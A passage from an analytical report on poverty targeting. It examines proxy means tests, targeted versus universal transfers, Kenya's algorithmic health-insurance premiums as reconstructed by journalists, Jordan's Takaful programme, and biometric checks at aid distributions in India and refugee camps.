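More advanced statistics hardly helped in Bangladesh. An ordinary regression had a recall of 51 percent, compared with 52 percent for a version that automatically drops less useful questions and 48 percent for a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

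### Targeted or universal grants

Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, tested whether governments should still target when their formulas are this inaccurate. They used surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. In each country, they used half of the households to fit a formula that predicted consumption from the government's list of questions, then applied it to the other half. They then divided a fixed budget, about the size of an existing national cash programme, among groups ranging from a small share of the population to everyone.

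One study compared programmes by adding up everyone's welfare, using a standard formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the income. By this measure, the best programme in Indonesia paid 19 percent of the population and missed 58 percent of the people it was meant to help. In Peru, the best one paid 18 percent and missed 52 percent. Both did much better than a universal grant, because spreading the same budget over everyone made each payment very small.

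So a programme can miss most of the poor and still rank best by this standard. The sum allows a large gain for one destitute family to make up for another getting nothing, which many people would not accept. Hanna and Olken also measured how often a programme included one household but excluded another with nearly the same income. In programmes with middling coverage, this happened about 20 percent of the time in Peru and 30 percent in Indonesia. They held the budget fixed, but acknowledged that voters might pay for a larger one if everybody benefited, as universalists argue.

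*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) fixes the goal instead of the budget, and covers 34 countries that are home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people. It estimates that targeted transfers could cut the extreme poverty rate there from 13 percent to 1 percent for $211 billion a year. Paying everyone a basic income equal to the poverty line would cost about five times as much. A fairer comparison is with a smaller universal payment, set in each country at the level needed to reach the same goal. Targeting would cost 57 percent as much as this smaller payment.

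Even so, the same improvement would cost only a quarter as much if governments knew exactly what every household consumed. Targeting saves the most in countries where few people are poor. In some of the poorest countries, universal payments would cost little more than the best targeted ones, so a government there would gain little from building an elaborate system to identify who is poor.

### How quickly predictions go out of date

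All these comparisons use fresh data, whereas real programmes often rely on old data. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) tracked proxy means tests through ten years of surveys in four African countries. The error rate began at 42.4 percent and rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. The researchers say a typical programme updates its data only every five to eight years, which would add about 9 to 14 percentage points.

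About three-quarters of the decline came from changes in the households themselves. A family may sell its cow while the registry still lists it. The rest came from changes in how the recorded facts relate to poverty. Once phones become cheap, owning one no longer shows that a family is comfortable, so the formula's weight for phones is wrong even if every answer is correct. The researchers recommend updating both the data and the formula every one to three years. The speed of the decline is uncertain because the Bangladesh study cites a later version of this work as finding a much faster loss of 9 points a year.

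Models that use phone data to identify poor people also become less accurate over time. In Togo, when either the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 10 to 14 percent, which removed nearly all of the model's advantage over choosing whole areas.

Neighbours may be better than a proxy means test at judging who will be poor next year. In Burkina Faso, Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2020), in *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting*, found that the test was 14 percent more accurate than community selection at first, but later became less accurate. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) reports that community selection was more accurate after just one year, partly because residents gave more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty. This makes the 26 percent recall of the community rankings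 in Bangladesh a little harder to interpret. Residents there met eight months after interviewers had measured consumption, so some of the households they seemed to misjudge may have become richer or poorer in the meantime.

Updating the data does not always help either. Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Shooting a Moving Target*, followed Colombian households before, during and after the economic crisis of 2020. Updating the answers in the proxy means test did not improve welfare compared with keeping the old ones. One likely reason is that the test relies on things such as a home's walls and roof, which stay the same when a family loses its income in a crisis.

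### When better prediction is worth paying for

A ministry that wants to reach more poor people can improve its formula, pay for more places or raise the grant. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) compares such options by calculating how much a small improvement in each would raise welfare and setting that against its cost. If a dollar raises welfare more in one use than in another, the ministry should move money there until the difference disappears.

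Suppose a programme has 50 places in a district with 210 poor households, and its formula gives 35 of those places to poor households. A perfect formula would reach 15 more poor households, while another 50 places, filled equally well, would reach 35 more. But the extra places would cost $50,000 at $1,000 a grant, so if a better survey cost only $4,000, the ministry might reasonably start with the survey. Earlier theoretical work found that extra places help far more than better prediction when a programme is very small, if costs are ignored. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues apply their method to cash transfers in Ethiopia, among other cases, and conclude that no single answer holds for every programme.

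A ministry can also make better use of the predictions it already has. When grants vary in size, programmes usually treat each prediction as exact and give the most money to the households that look poorest. Some of those households look so poor only because of random error. Yamin adjusts each household's estimated need using the estimates for all the others, and gives less weight to imprecise estimates. This reduces the largest grants and spreads the money more widely.

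In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, Yamin's rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual practice, with the same predictions and budget. Using the new rule with the existing formula also came closer to the ideal allocation than using the old rule with a machine-learning model. These are simulations, and the measure of success penalises grants that lift a household above the poverty line, which not everyone would count as a fault. Still, a ministry could try the rule without buying new data or a more complicated model.

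### Accuracy and control

Accuracy figures measure how well a method identifies households that fit a definition of poverty somebody has already chosen. In Bangladesh, the researchers measured poverty by consumption but asked residents to identify households with the lowest "socio-economic status". Residents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a household headed by a widow or widower than an otherwise similar one. If that household consumed slightly too much to count as poor, the researchers counted the choice as an error.

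*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues that people who build such models often don't justify the measure they predict or explain what it leaves out, and that this closes off debate about what poverty is. The criticism applies less to the Bangladesh team, which also tested the methods against people's own view of whether they were poor. By that measure, the proxy means test still did better than the community ranking, but by a much smaller margin.

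People in Cox's Bazar also judged the methods differently from the researchers. In a later survey of 1,100 households, 79 percent thought the community selection was fair, and 45 percent thought the phone-based selection was. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the two programmes paid very different amounts, about $9 and $300, and the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked. Many respondents said they had no idea how the programme had chosen anyone. Earlier experiments also had mixed results. People in Indonesia were more satisfied with community selection, while people in Niger were more likely to see a proxy means test as legitimate.

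Accuracy affects how much governments need to depend on phone companies. Critics of datafication worry that only a few organisations can handle the data aid relies on. The Bangladesh study estimates that in 66 of 95 countries, a proxy means test is more accurate and better value than targeting with phone data, so the case for relying on operators there would have to rest on speed. The exceptions are countries with very little money for each household, and their governments may also be the least able to bargain with an operator.

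Even if a formula has a low error rate, the families it misses may not be able to do anything about it. Officials who keep the formula's weights secret usually do so to stop households from tailoring their answers, and Hanna and Olken cite evidence from Colombia that supports this concern. As the formula there became known, a suspicious number of households gave answers that put them just below the cut-off. But if the weights are secret, villagers can hardly check a local official's claim that they are not on the list.

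In one experiment in Indonesia, every village head received a list of households eligible for subsidised rice. In some villages, the government also posted identification cards directly to those households. These villages received 26 percent more of the rice, although the government had not changed the formula or the list.

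## Who chooses the formula and its errors

When Indonesia's government posted cards to eligible households, villagers received more of their rice but gained no say over who was eligible. Officials had already decided this by choosing what the formula should predict, which survey to fit it to and where to set the cut-off. These choices also determine which mistakes a programme makes and who bears them.

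Statisticians can calculate the effects of each choice, but they can't make the choice on technical grounds alone. Surveys of consumption, for example, usually count the food that a family grows and eats. This makes sense if a government wants to find hungry people, but less so if it wants to charge families for health insurance, because they can't use that food to pay premiums. The survey's coverage also matters, because if interviewers visited few slums, the formula's weights will mostly reflect people who live elsewhere.

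Kenya's government has made these choices for almost every household without a salary. We know an unusual amount about how it made them because reporters obtained internal documents and rebuilt the formula.

### A law that few people could check

allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover in 2023, most of them people with formal jobs. Informal workers could join the old National Hospital Insurance Fund for a flat 500 shillings a month. In October 2024 the government replaced the fund with the Social Health Authority and made registration compulsory. Employers now deduct 2.75 percent of each salary. Other households owe 2.75 percent of the income that a proxy means test estimates for them.

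*The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (Kenya Gazette, 2024) makes the health minister responsible for developing the test with the minister for social protection. The same test identifies destitute households whose premiums the state should pay. Everyone else owes at least 300 shillings a month, so a household that earns 5,000 shillings a month owes 6 percent of its income even if the formula estimates that income perfectly. Informal households must also pay for a whole year at once, while employees pay monthly.

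The government published the formula with these rules in March 2024. But according to Africa Uncensored's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), the main article of an investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Guardian, the published formula referred only to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators" and did not list them. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, said it "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian". Because the indicators were not listed, Kenyans could not use the law to check their own bills.

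In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom, used the country's access-to-information law to ask the Authority for the variables and their weights. The Authority did not answer until the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it sent ten pages that named the survey, the formula and the 43 variables, but not the weights, as Lighthouse Reports explains.

The reporters therefore had to estimate the weights themselves. They illustrate the result with an invented couple, Kamau and Wanjiku, who farm a small plot in Murang'a County and have had a bad harvest. A phone adds 2,970 shillings to the couple's estimated monthly income, electricity adds 2,139 and a radio 1,234. An iron roof subtracts 1,710, presumably because the formula compares it with tiles here, rather than with thatch as in Safi's case. The formula doesn't include the bad harvest. It puts the couple's income at 18,500 shillings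 when they earn 11,000, so they owe 509 shillings a month instead of 303.

Once somebody had chosen the survey and the list of questions, the regression produced a value of 1,234 shillings for a radio, and no official had to decide that number.

### Deciding whom to overcharge

David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the test in 2023 for Palladium, a consultancy that advised the health ministry with money from USAID, the American aid agency. The designers knew that their regression would make poor households look richer than they were and rich households poorer. Khaoya told the reporters that the designers could adjust the test to assess poor households more accurately, which meant undercharging more of the rich, or to assess rich households more accurately, which meant overcharging more of the poor. By his account, the government chose the second option.

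The Elephant, a Kenyan publication that also carried the investigation, quotes his reasoning that a rich person who receives a low bill "will never own up", while a poor person who receives a high bill has every reason to appeal.

That is a sensible way to find mistakes if appeals work. But it relies on the people with the least time and money to find them, and they may go without treatment while they wait. Muchangi (2025), in *SHA to snoop on mobile money, KRA records*, reported that the Authority typically did not consider appeals against premiums below 1,000 shillings. According to the Authority's later figures, at least 92 percent of informal households have premiums below that level. If officials kept to this practice, almost none of the poor households that Khaoya expected to appeal could have got a hearing.

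The Authority said in May 2026 that any member could ask for a review and would get a prompt response. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, struggled to pay her premium while she was pregnant. She used the automated appeal line, which refused her without giving a reason.

Protecting poor households would also have cost money. To correct Kamau and Wanjiku's bill, the ministry would have to cut their estimated income by about 40 percent. If it cut everyone's estimate by the same proportion, the couple would save about 206 shillings a month. But a household with a correctly estimated income of 60,000 shillings would pay 981 instead of 1,650, and the Authority would lose 669. It could limit the loss by charging the minimum to everyone with a low estimate and leaving other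 bills unchanged, but taxpayers or better-off members would still have to make up the difference.

So the government was also choosing who should pay for its uncertainty. A statistician could have told ministers how many poor families each option would overcharge, but ministers had to decide whether the extra revenue justified it. Kenyans could hardly debate that decision when they did not know the government had faced it.

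### Warnings before the launch

The Authority hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the test. In its report, which the reporters obtained, IDinsight called the test "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". According to Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues' summary of the criticism, the survey behind the test contained too many middle-income households and too few from the poorest areas. The survey was also several years old, and Kenyans had been through repeated economic shocks since. IDinsight thought that unless the government found newer data, the test was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

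Newer national data did not exist, so IDinsight proposed changes to the formula. One model would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and separate models would then place each household in a narrower band. IDinsight also added fixed rules. For example, a household whose head was retired, out of work or a housewife would automatically go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. In writing this rule, the consultants made a judgment about who is poor, though the Authority could reject it.

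IDinsight expected predictions for low-income households to improve by 7 percent but refused to guarantee that the model would be better overall. It also recommended a way for people to contest unfair results. It delivered the code by the end of September 2024, days before the launch, and left the Authority's staff and Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, to install it.

Neither Safaricom nor the Authority told the reporters whether they had ever used the new code. The version the Authority disclosed in November 2025 was the old one. According to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026), the Authority later said it had used outside experts' reports to improve the test but did not specify the changes. More than a year after the launch, people outside the Authority still could not be certain which model determined the bills.

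One source told the reporters that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had warned that the test would handle irregular earnings poorly. A former UN employee with direct knowledge of the UN's consultations said the UN had advised against launching the test in its current form. Some health ministry staff also resisted, but an insider said pressure to go ahead came from "a very high place".

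These people spoke anonymously, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the IDinsight report. But a public statement supports one of the most damaging claims. An engineer said that when officials saw how much money the test would raise, they asked for a version with "a higher yield". In February 2025 the health minister, Deborah Mlongo, said that the average informal premium was 560 shillings and had to reach 880 for the scheme to be sustainable.

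She expected a new algorithm to close the gap by checking people's answers against state databases and other records, which Muchangi says include mobile-money transactions, electricity payments, tax files and vehicle registrations. The ministry said that many applicants had falsely claimed to own no land or to live in mud houses. If such claims were common, better checks could fairly raise some bills. But the target of 880 came from the scheme's budget. Because the rate was fixed at 2.75 percent, the scheme could reach the target only by raising its estimates of the same households' incomes by more than half.

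### Rebuilding the model

To test the formula, the reporters obtained the 2021 household survey that the government had used and matched the 43 variables to the survey's questions. They fitted separate regressions for urban and rural households, using 80 percent of each group, and tested them on the rest. The model explained 66 percent of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46 percent among rural ones, which is fairly normal for a proxy means test.

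The formula still did badly for the poorest households, overestimating the consumption of 80 percent of them and estimating 16 percent correctly. It placed 39 percent of the poorest two-fifths of households above that group, and more than half of the poorest quarter above that quarter. It underestimated the consumption of over 60 percent of the wealthiest households.

An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a, one of the households in the survey, drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. Under the model, they would pay more than two and a half times what they should, partly because they own a radio, they have a covered toilet, and the farmer once completed a year of vocational school.

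Households made up mostly of women were, on average, less likely to be poor than households made up mostly of men. The model relied on this pattern, so it was more likely to miss such households when they were poor. The same happened to poor people with electricity, a secondary education or an address in a richer county.

The reporters also built the version that IDinsight had proposed, which put only 47 percent of households in the right band, compared with 54 percent for the original. *Hiding Behind AI* reports that this version significantly overcharged more than half of poor households, and some households that should have paid 300 shillings would have paid 800 or more. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of the method, both versions overestimated the earnings of nearly half of low-income households. The figures may differ because the two accounts define poor households or overcharging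 differently. By either account, the error affects a large share of the people the reform was supposed to help.

The reporters did not have the Authority's own weights, and its engineers may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results without disclosing how. Academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction. It tends to overcharge the poor because of the type of regression the Authority says it uses, though the exact size of the error is less certain. Trained interviewers collected the survey answers, whereas real applicants fill in a form about themselves, with some automatic checks. Only applicants who understate what they own would get lower bills than the reconstruction predicts.

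Khaoya's own research points to smaller errors. In *Social protection in Kenya*, Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025) designed a test for choosing whom to subsidise. The paper's summary reports an exclusion error of only 2.7 percent when the test targets the poorest quarter of households, and 25.9 percent when it targets the poorest 40 percent. The inclusion error was just under 30 percent either way. The 2.7 percent figure is hard to reconcile with a reconstruction that misplaces more than half of the poorest quarter, unless the two studies count errors differently. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya withdrew the paper in May 2026, the month the investigation appeared, and the notice gives no reason. The paper is therefore a poor basis for defending the test.

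### What a bill of 650 shillings implies

A community health volunteer whom the reporters call Grace helps people in a crowded part of eastern Nairobi fill in the form. Many of them have no savings, and some live on the street. She says the test assigns most of them a monthly premium of 650 shillings (about $5). Dividing a premium by 0.0275 gives the income the formula must have predicted.

| Monthly premium (shillings) | Predicted monthly income (shillings) | What the premium represents |
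|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,900 or less | Legal minimum |
| 560 | 20,400 | Average informal premium in early 2025 |
| 650 | 23,600 | Bill that Grace says most of her clients get |
| 850 | 30,900 | Most that 92 percent of informal households pay |
| 880 | 32,000 | Average that the minister wanted |

Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living, got a bill for a premium of 650 shillings a month after she broke her leg. Because informal members pay a year in advance, she had to find 7,800 shillings before surgeons would operate. Her friends raised less than half of it, and the hospital sent her home for a week before it treated her. An accurate estimate would not have solved this problem, because she would still have owed at least the minimum premium of 3,600 shillings for the year.

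The Elephant calculates that 650 shillings can be 10 percent or more of income for people below the poverty line. This is probably true for someone who lives alone, but it seems too high for most families. Kenya's statistics office sets the line per adult and counts each child as a fraction of an adult. In towns, the line was 7,193 shillings a month in 2021, so a household equivalent to four adults could have nearly 28,800 shillings and still be poor. A bill of 650 shillings would be 2.3 percent of that income. To show that the test overcharged a household, we would need to know its actual income as well as its bill.

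The Authority's defence has the same gap. *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* (Bosire) and *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) both report its figures. Premiums are 300 to 500 shillings for 45 percent of informal households, 501 to 850 for another 47 percent, and above 3,500 for only 0.4 percent. The Authority concluded that the test mostly puts households in the lower bands and does not force them into high payments.

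Suppose that 50 households in a town should pay 300 shillings and another 50 should pay 800. If the Authority swapped their bills, every household would have the wrong one, but the share in each band would stay the same. A family billed 800 shillings when it should pay 300 still counts towards the Authority's 92 percent. To show that the test was accurate, the Authority would have to visit a random sample of members, measure what they consume and compare the results with their bills.

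The Authority's better argument is that the old system charged a flat fee of 500 shillings, which took 5 percent of an income of 10,000, while somebody with a salary of a million paid 1,700 shillings, or 0.17 percent. A percentage of true income would be fairer. However, a household pays more than the old fee whenever the formula puts its income above 18,200 shillings, whatever it really earns. The reporters showed that the formula makes large errors, but they didn't compare it with a flat fee or any other method, so their work doesn't show whether the alternatives would be better or worse.

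### Few people pay

The government has kept the test. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, describes it as still in use in November 2026. The president had just told parliament that 33.7 million people were registered, but registration doesn't mean somebody has paid and can use the insurance. The Authority counted 4.78 million active contributors in its report for March. It had 4.2 million members with formal jobs, whose employers deduct the premium automatically. If nearly all of them were paying, only about 600,000 of the 12.6 million members in informal work were. Nation had earlier put the number paying an assessed premium at under a million.

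Overcharging can't explain all of the low payment. Muchangi notes that 80 percent of the members who owed the old fund's flat fee couldn't keep up their payments either. But low payment weakens the case for the government's deliberate decision to risk overcharging poor households, because a high bill brings in nothing if the family doesn't pay it. The decision may have raised much less money than its designers expected.

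The state does pay premiums for some of the poorest. Mzalendo (2026), a group that monitors Kenya's parliament, records that this reportedly took 3.56 billion shillings of public money in one financial year, and that complaints about the test continue. Deputy President Kithure Kindiki has promised a new tool, according to The Standard. Beatrice Kairu, a health policy expert quoted in The Standard's *Health reforms*, wants the government to replace the algorithm with a few simple income bands. Bands would be easier to understand, but officials would still need a way to decide which band a charcoal seller belongs in.

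Kenyans have also gone to court. In July 2024 three High Court judges struck down the laws behind the scheme because the public had no meaningful say in them. The Court of Appeal suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal, so the launch went ahead. The High Court of Kenya's *Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another* (2025) records a later challenge to the means test. The petitioners said the test discriminated against employees, who pay a share of their gross salary, while it estimates what other households have left after meeting their obligations. The state replied that the rate was the same for everyone and only the method of determining income differed. Neither side addressed the error that the reporters later measured, in which the formula charges a poor informal household as if it were richer. Litigation over the Authority was continuing in June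 2026, when a judge moved another constitutional petition to a court that was already hearing similar cases (Capital News, *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division*, 2026).

### Jordan's Takaful

Jordan is a middle-income country, and its officials can check much of what applicants tell them against state databases. If a formula misjudges poor families even there, missing records can't be the whole explanation. The World Bank also helped to finance the programme, so Jordan is a useful comparison for judging how much a lender's support matters.

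Takaful, now officially the Unified Cash Transfer Program, gives cash to poor Jordanian families. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, first checks basic conditions such as citizenship. It then uses 57 indicators to rank the remaining applicants by how poor they seem, and pays the poorest. Human Rights Watch studied the system in *Automated Neglect* (2023), which draws on 70 interviews.

Human Rights Watch doubted that two of the indicators, water and electricity use, were reliable signs of a family's wealth. A family with an old refrigerator, for example, can use more electricity than a richer family with a new one. Some applicants believed the programme had marked them down for owning a car, though the car was old and they needed it to get to work.

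Household size shows how a formula can include a political decision made elsewhere. A Jordanian man who marries a foreigner can pass on his citizenship, but a Jordanian woman cannot. The programme counts only citizens, so it undercounts her household and is less likely to help her. The economists who fitted the weights relied on the nationality law when they used household size in this way, though they did not write it.

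Neither the government nor the World Bank had published the full list of indicators or their weights. Human Rights Watch therefore could not rebuild the formula, and its interviews show how mistakes happen but not how often. It recommended universal benefits instead. The Bank's argument about fixed budgets supports ranking families but not hiding the weights from them. The usual reason for secrecy, that applicants would tailor their answers, is weaker where officials can check those answers.

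### Who held the decision

The World Bank helped to pay for a proxy formula in Jordan and reportedly warned Kenya's government about one. These positions may be consistent, because Jordan's Takaful programme only ranks families, whereas Kenya uses each estimate to set a bill. Pulling estimates towards the average distorts the bills but not the ranking. The Bank could reasonably accept such a formula for choosing who receives aid and still object to using it to set charges.

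In Kenya, foreign advisers influenced the policy but did not make the final decision. A consultancy with American funding helped to design the proxy means test, and its economists shaped the options that ministers saw by recommending that kind of test. But Khaoya says the government decided which error to accept. If the reporters' sources are right, it then went ahead against the advice of two international organisations and its own evaluator, which is evidence against the view that donors simply dictate policy to governments. In Jordan, the lender and the government supported the same approach, so that case provides little evidence about which of them would have prevailed in a dispute.

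The consultants' role makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. IDinsight told the reporters that it had made technical recommendations and that its contract did not cover further work to improve the model. Palladium advised the ministry, the ministry made the rules, and the Authority and Safaricom were responsible for installing any changes. Nduta could not have learned from her bill which of them had set it at 650 shillings.

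County officials had more control under Kenya's earlier scheme of free insurance for poor households. Maritim and colleagues found that counties took over choosing recipients from the national government, partly because national data were incomplete. The counties used different methods and left some eligible people out. KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2022) also reports that political interests sometimes drove the selection. A national formula leaves less room for political influence, but a destitute family that it misclassifies now has to persuade the Authority in Nairobi instead of a county official.

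## Whether recipients can refuse or challenge biometric checks

A biometric check can stop an eligible family from getting food. Even if the family is on the list and its ration is in the warehouse, the software may not recognise the person who comes to collect it. The harm depends partly on how often this happens, but even more on how staff respond.

### How a check fails

When Safi registered, the contractor's software stored her fingerprint as a template. A new scan of the same finger never gives quite the same numbers, because she may press harder or have a cut. The software therefore calculates a match score for how similar the new scan is to the template, and accepts her if the score reaches a threshold. Madianou and Hill (2025), in *Digital Identity, Datafication and Epidermalisation in a Refugee Camp*, report a threshold of 70 percent similarity for the face scans that shops use in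 Mae La, a refugee camp in Thailand.

A false rejection happens when a genuine recipient scores below the matching threshold, and a false acceptance when an impostor scores above it. Suppose 50,000 people are due food at a distribution and the scanners falsely reject 2 percent of them, or 1,000 people. Another 500 people queue with the cards of recipients who have died or left, and the scanners accept 10 of them. If the agency lowers the threshold, perhaps only 250 genuine recipients are rejected but 50 impostors are accepted, so the agency feeds 750 more genuine recipients and 40 more impostors.

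A manual fallback can help far more than a better scanner. If scanners wrongly reject 1,000 people, halving the error rate would still leave 500 without food. But if clerks check those rejected against a ration card and a photograph, and recognise 95 percent of them, only 50 go without food. Checking 1,000 people at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or a long day for ten clerks. The fallback also gives impostors a second chance. If the clerks accept half of the 490 impostors the scanners caught, the agency stops only 245.

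Scanning again helps less than we might expect, because some people are harder to scan, such as manual labourers with worn fingerprints. If failures were random, a second scan would clear all but 20 of the 1,000. *Benefits and Risks of Using Biometric Technologies in Humanitarian Aid Efforts* (Sanz-Kimura, 2022) reports that fingerprint readers are also less reliable for older people, and that face recognition works better on lighter skin. Biometric Update's *Biometrics collection from refugees and vulnerable people questioned by analysts* reports that cooking burns are more likely to damage women's fingerprints.

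If a biometric system wrongly rejected 2 percent of 50,000 recipients at each monthly distribution, and the failures were random, about 10,800 people would miss at least one ration over a year. If the same 1,000 people failed every time, each would miss all twelve. Aid agencies would need to publish how often checks fail for each person to show which case is closer to the truth, but Tsui and Shaughnessy (2024), in *Technocolonialism and biometrics*, note that little data exists even on overall failure rates.

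### Two experiments in India

The strongest evidence on how these checks affect recipients comes from two Indian states. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studies smartcards that the government introduced in Andhra Pradesh for a public employment scheme and for pensions. The study area had 19 million people. A lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to get the cards early and 45 to wait more than two years.

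A worker put her card into a reader, which selected one of her ten fingers at random and compared its print with those stored on the card. If they matched, she got her wages and a printed receipt. A local woman employed by the bank's contractor ran the reader in the village, so workers no longer had to travel to a post office.

Under the old system, an official could report 150 rupees of work for someone who had earned 100, pay her 90 and keep 60. Households in subdistricts with the new system earned 24 percent more from the employment scheme, although the government spent no more on it. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage, the share of spending that never reached workers, was 18 percent there and 31 percent elsewhere. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers had to adjust for the many households that held several job cards.

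Much of the gain went to people who had been getting nothing while officials claimed wages in their names. Once these people had smartcards, officials could no longer collect their wages without their fingerprints. Officials seem to have responded by giving them real work, since the share of households working on the scheme rose by 7 percentage points, from 42 percent.

The researchers found no group that had lost out, probably because the government did not insist on a scan. After two years, only about half of payments went to people with cards. The contractor paid everyone else in cash from a paper list, and their payments sped up just as much. The moves to banks and to payment in villages seem to explain the faster service, while leakage fell only among people with cards. The comparison between people with and without cards was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

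With the paper list still in use, the cards did not significantly reduce the number of households on the employment scheme that did not exist or had moved away, which made up about 11 percent of those sampled. Even so, the programme easily paid for itself. Among recipients who had used a card or enrolled for one, at least 90 percent preferred the new system, although 60 percent of workers and 67 percent of pensioners feared that the reader would not work when they came to collect their money.

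The same researchers found a much worse result in Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied stricter identity checks in the ration shops that sell subsidised grain. They combined a randomised rollout of the checks with a natural experiment based on a later change in government rules. Requiring a fingerprint match did not reduce corruption by itself, and families who had not already registered an identity number received about 10 percent less.

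The government then began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them, a step known as reconciliation. If a shop received 1,000 kilos and its records showed that customers had collected 800, officials assumed that 200 remained and sent only 800 the next month. If the dealer had already sold those 200 kilos illegally, he had too little grain for his customers. Corruption fell during the reforms, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point.

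The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute even the gains, arguing in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that reconciliation was too short-lived to change their diagnosis of "pain without gain". Both sides accept that legitimate recipients suffered.

Two differences in design probably explain most of the contrast. Andhra Pradesh paid people who had no card, whereas Jharkhand made the check a condition of getting grain. The money that Andhra Pradesh's officials could no longer steal also stayed in the scheme and reached workers, while Jharkhand's government reduced what it sent to the shops. The states differ in other ways too, including administrative capacity and whether they handed out cash or grain, so the comparison between them is less certain than the results within each. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar later reviewed both studies, and their first recommendation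 to governments was to build in safeguards.

It would have been hard to run either experiment in a refugee camp or a very poor country. India is a lower-middle-income country whose states run enormous programmes and keep detailed payment records. Andhra Pradesh could not introduce the cards everywhere at once, so it could set the order by lottery and keep to it. An agency feeding a camp in an emergency often has one database for everybody and can't easily make half the camp wait two years. According to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, Andhra Pradesh also had more administrative capacity than many other Indian states and put great political effort into the project. A weaker government might not get the same benefits, and refugees can't vote out the people who run their rations.

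### What refugees in Kakuma feared

Most evidence from camps comes from interviews, which can show why people object to a check but not how many people it harms. In June 2013, UNHCR and WFP began checking fingerprints at food distributions in one part of Kakuma, a camp in northern Kenya. Somali elders there asked for larger rations in return. *Infrastructure of compassionate repression* (Iazzolino, 2020) draws on interviews with 40 Somali refugees in Kakuma and 12 in Nairobi who regularly visited family in the camp.

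He arrived soon after Somali militants had killed 71 people at a Nairobi shopping centre, when Kenya's government was threatening to send Somali refugees home. Many refugees thought the police would use their fingerprints to catch them outside the camp. Others feared that if they returned to Somalia and had to flee again, a fingerprint match would bar them from aid. One man, whose father had been strangled in Somalia, said he would have to burn his fingertips to come back.

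Some of these fears were mistaken. Several refugees believed that living in Kakuma gave them a fast track to resettlement abroad, which UNHCR staff said was untrue. But the camp's manager, a Kenyan official, told Iazzolino that refugees had to stay in the camp and that he expected the government to get full access to the data. In 2017 the government took over refugee registration, with UNHCR's support. Kenyan citizens had reason to worry too. Drought had led some Somali Kenyans to register as refugees to get food, and Coda Story reports that officials later refused national identity cards to tens of thousands of Somali Kenyans because they were already on refugee records.

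The check also threatened the income of poorer families. One young man taught English in Nairobi and left his ration card with his mother in the camp. She collected his household's food and sold it, hoping to open a small shop. Under the new system, UNHCR would have to register her as head of the household before she could collect the food, and she could barely afford the ride to its office. Women who could no longer sell spare rations said they had to borrow from richer Somali families. One had previously worked for three months to repay $10.

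UNHCR and WFP saw much better results. A 2015 assessment found that 21 percent fewer people were receiving food after eight months, which saved $1.4 million a month. In a WFP survey, 77 percent of refugees were satisfied with how the agencies introduced biometric checks, and 60 percent said distributions were faster and more orderly.

These findings are compatible with the interviews. The savings figure does not distinguish between a ration claimed on a dead person's card and one that the teacher's mother was selling to support her family. Iazzolino first heard about the pilot from refugees in Nairobi whose families it had hurt, so his interviews may give too much weight to people who lost out. WFP, on the other hand, was asking people about a system it required them to use to get food.

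In Kakuma, as in Jharkhand but not Andhra Pradesh, the savings did not go to the recipients. Elders asked for larger rations, which would have returned some of the savings to the camp, much as Andhra Pradesh's scheme returned stolen wages to workers. A UNHCR officer, however, thought the elders had failed to understand the project.

### When a face is "not valid"

In Mae La, a refugee whom Madianou and Hill call Naw Min buys rice and cooking oil at a shop where the shopkeeper scans her face with his phone. When the scan fails, as it often does, she calls her husband to come and have his face scanned instead, and later she has to visit an aid organisation's office for a new picture. "There must be something wrong with my face," she told the researchers. Other refugees described their faces as "not valid". People can easily mistake the software's error for a fault of their own if nobody explains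 that it has an adjustable threshold.

Refugees in Dadaab, another camp in Kenya, described similar problems. Siad (2024), in *Challenges and risks associated with biometric-enabled cash assistance*, interviewed a mechanic who missed a month's food money because the reader did not detect his fingerprints. His wife sometimes scans her finger instead. Both families rely on another relative as a fallback, but someone who lives alone can't do this. The Dadaab programme also deactivates a recipient's card after three months of missed checks. Some young people told Siad that fear of losing the money was one reason they stayed in the camp, although it offered little work.

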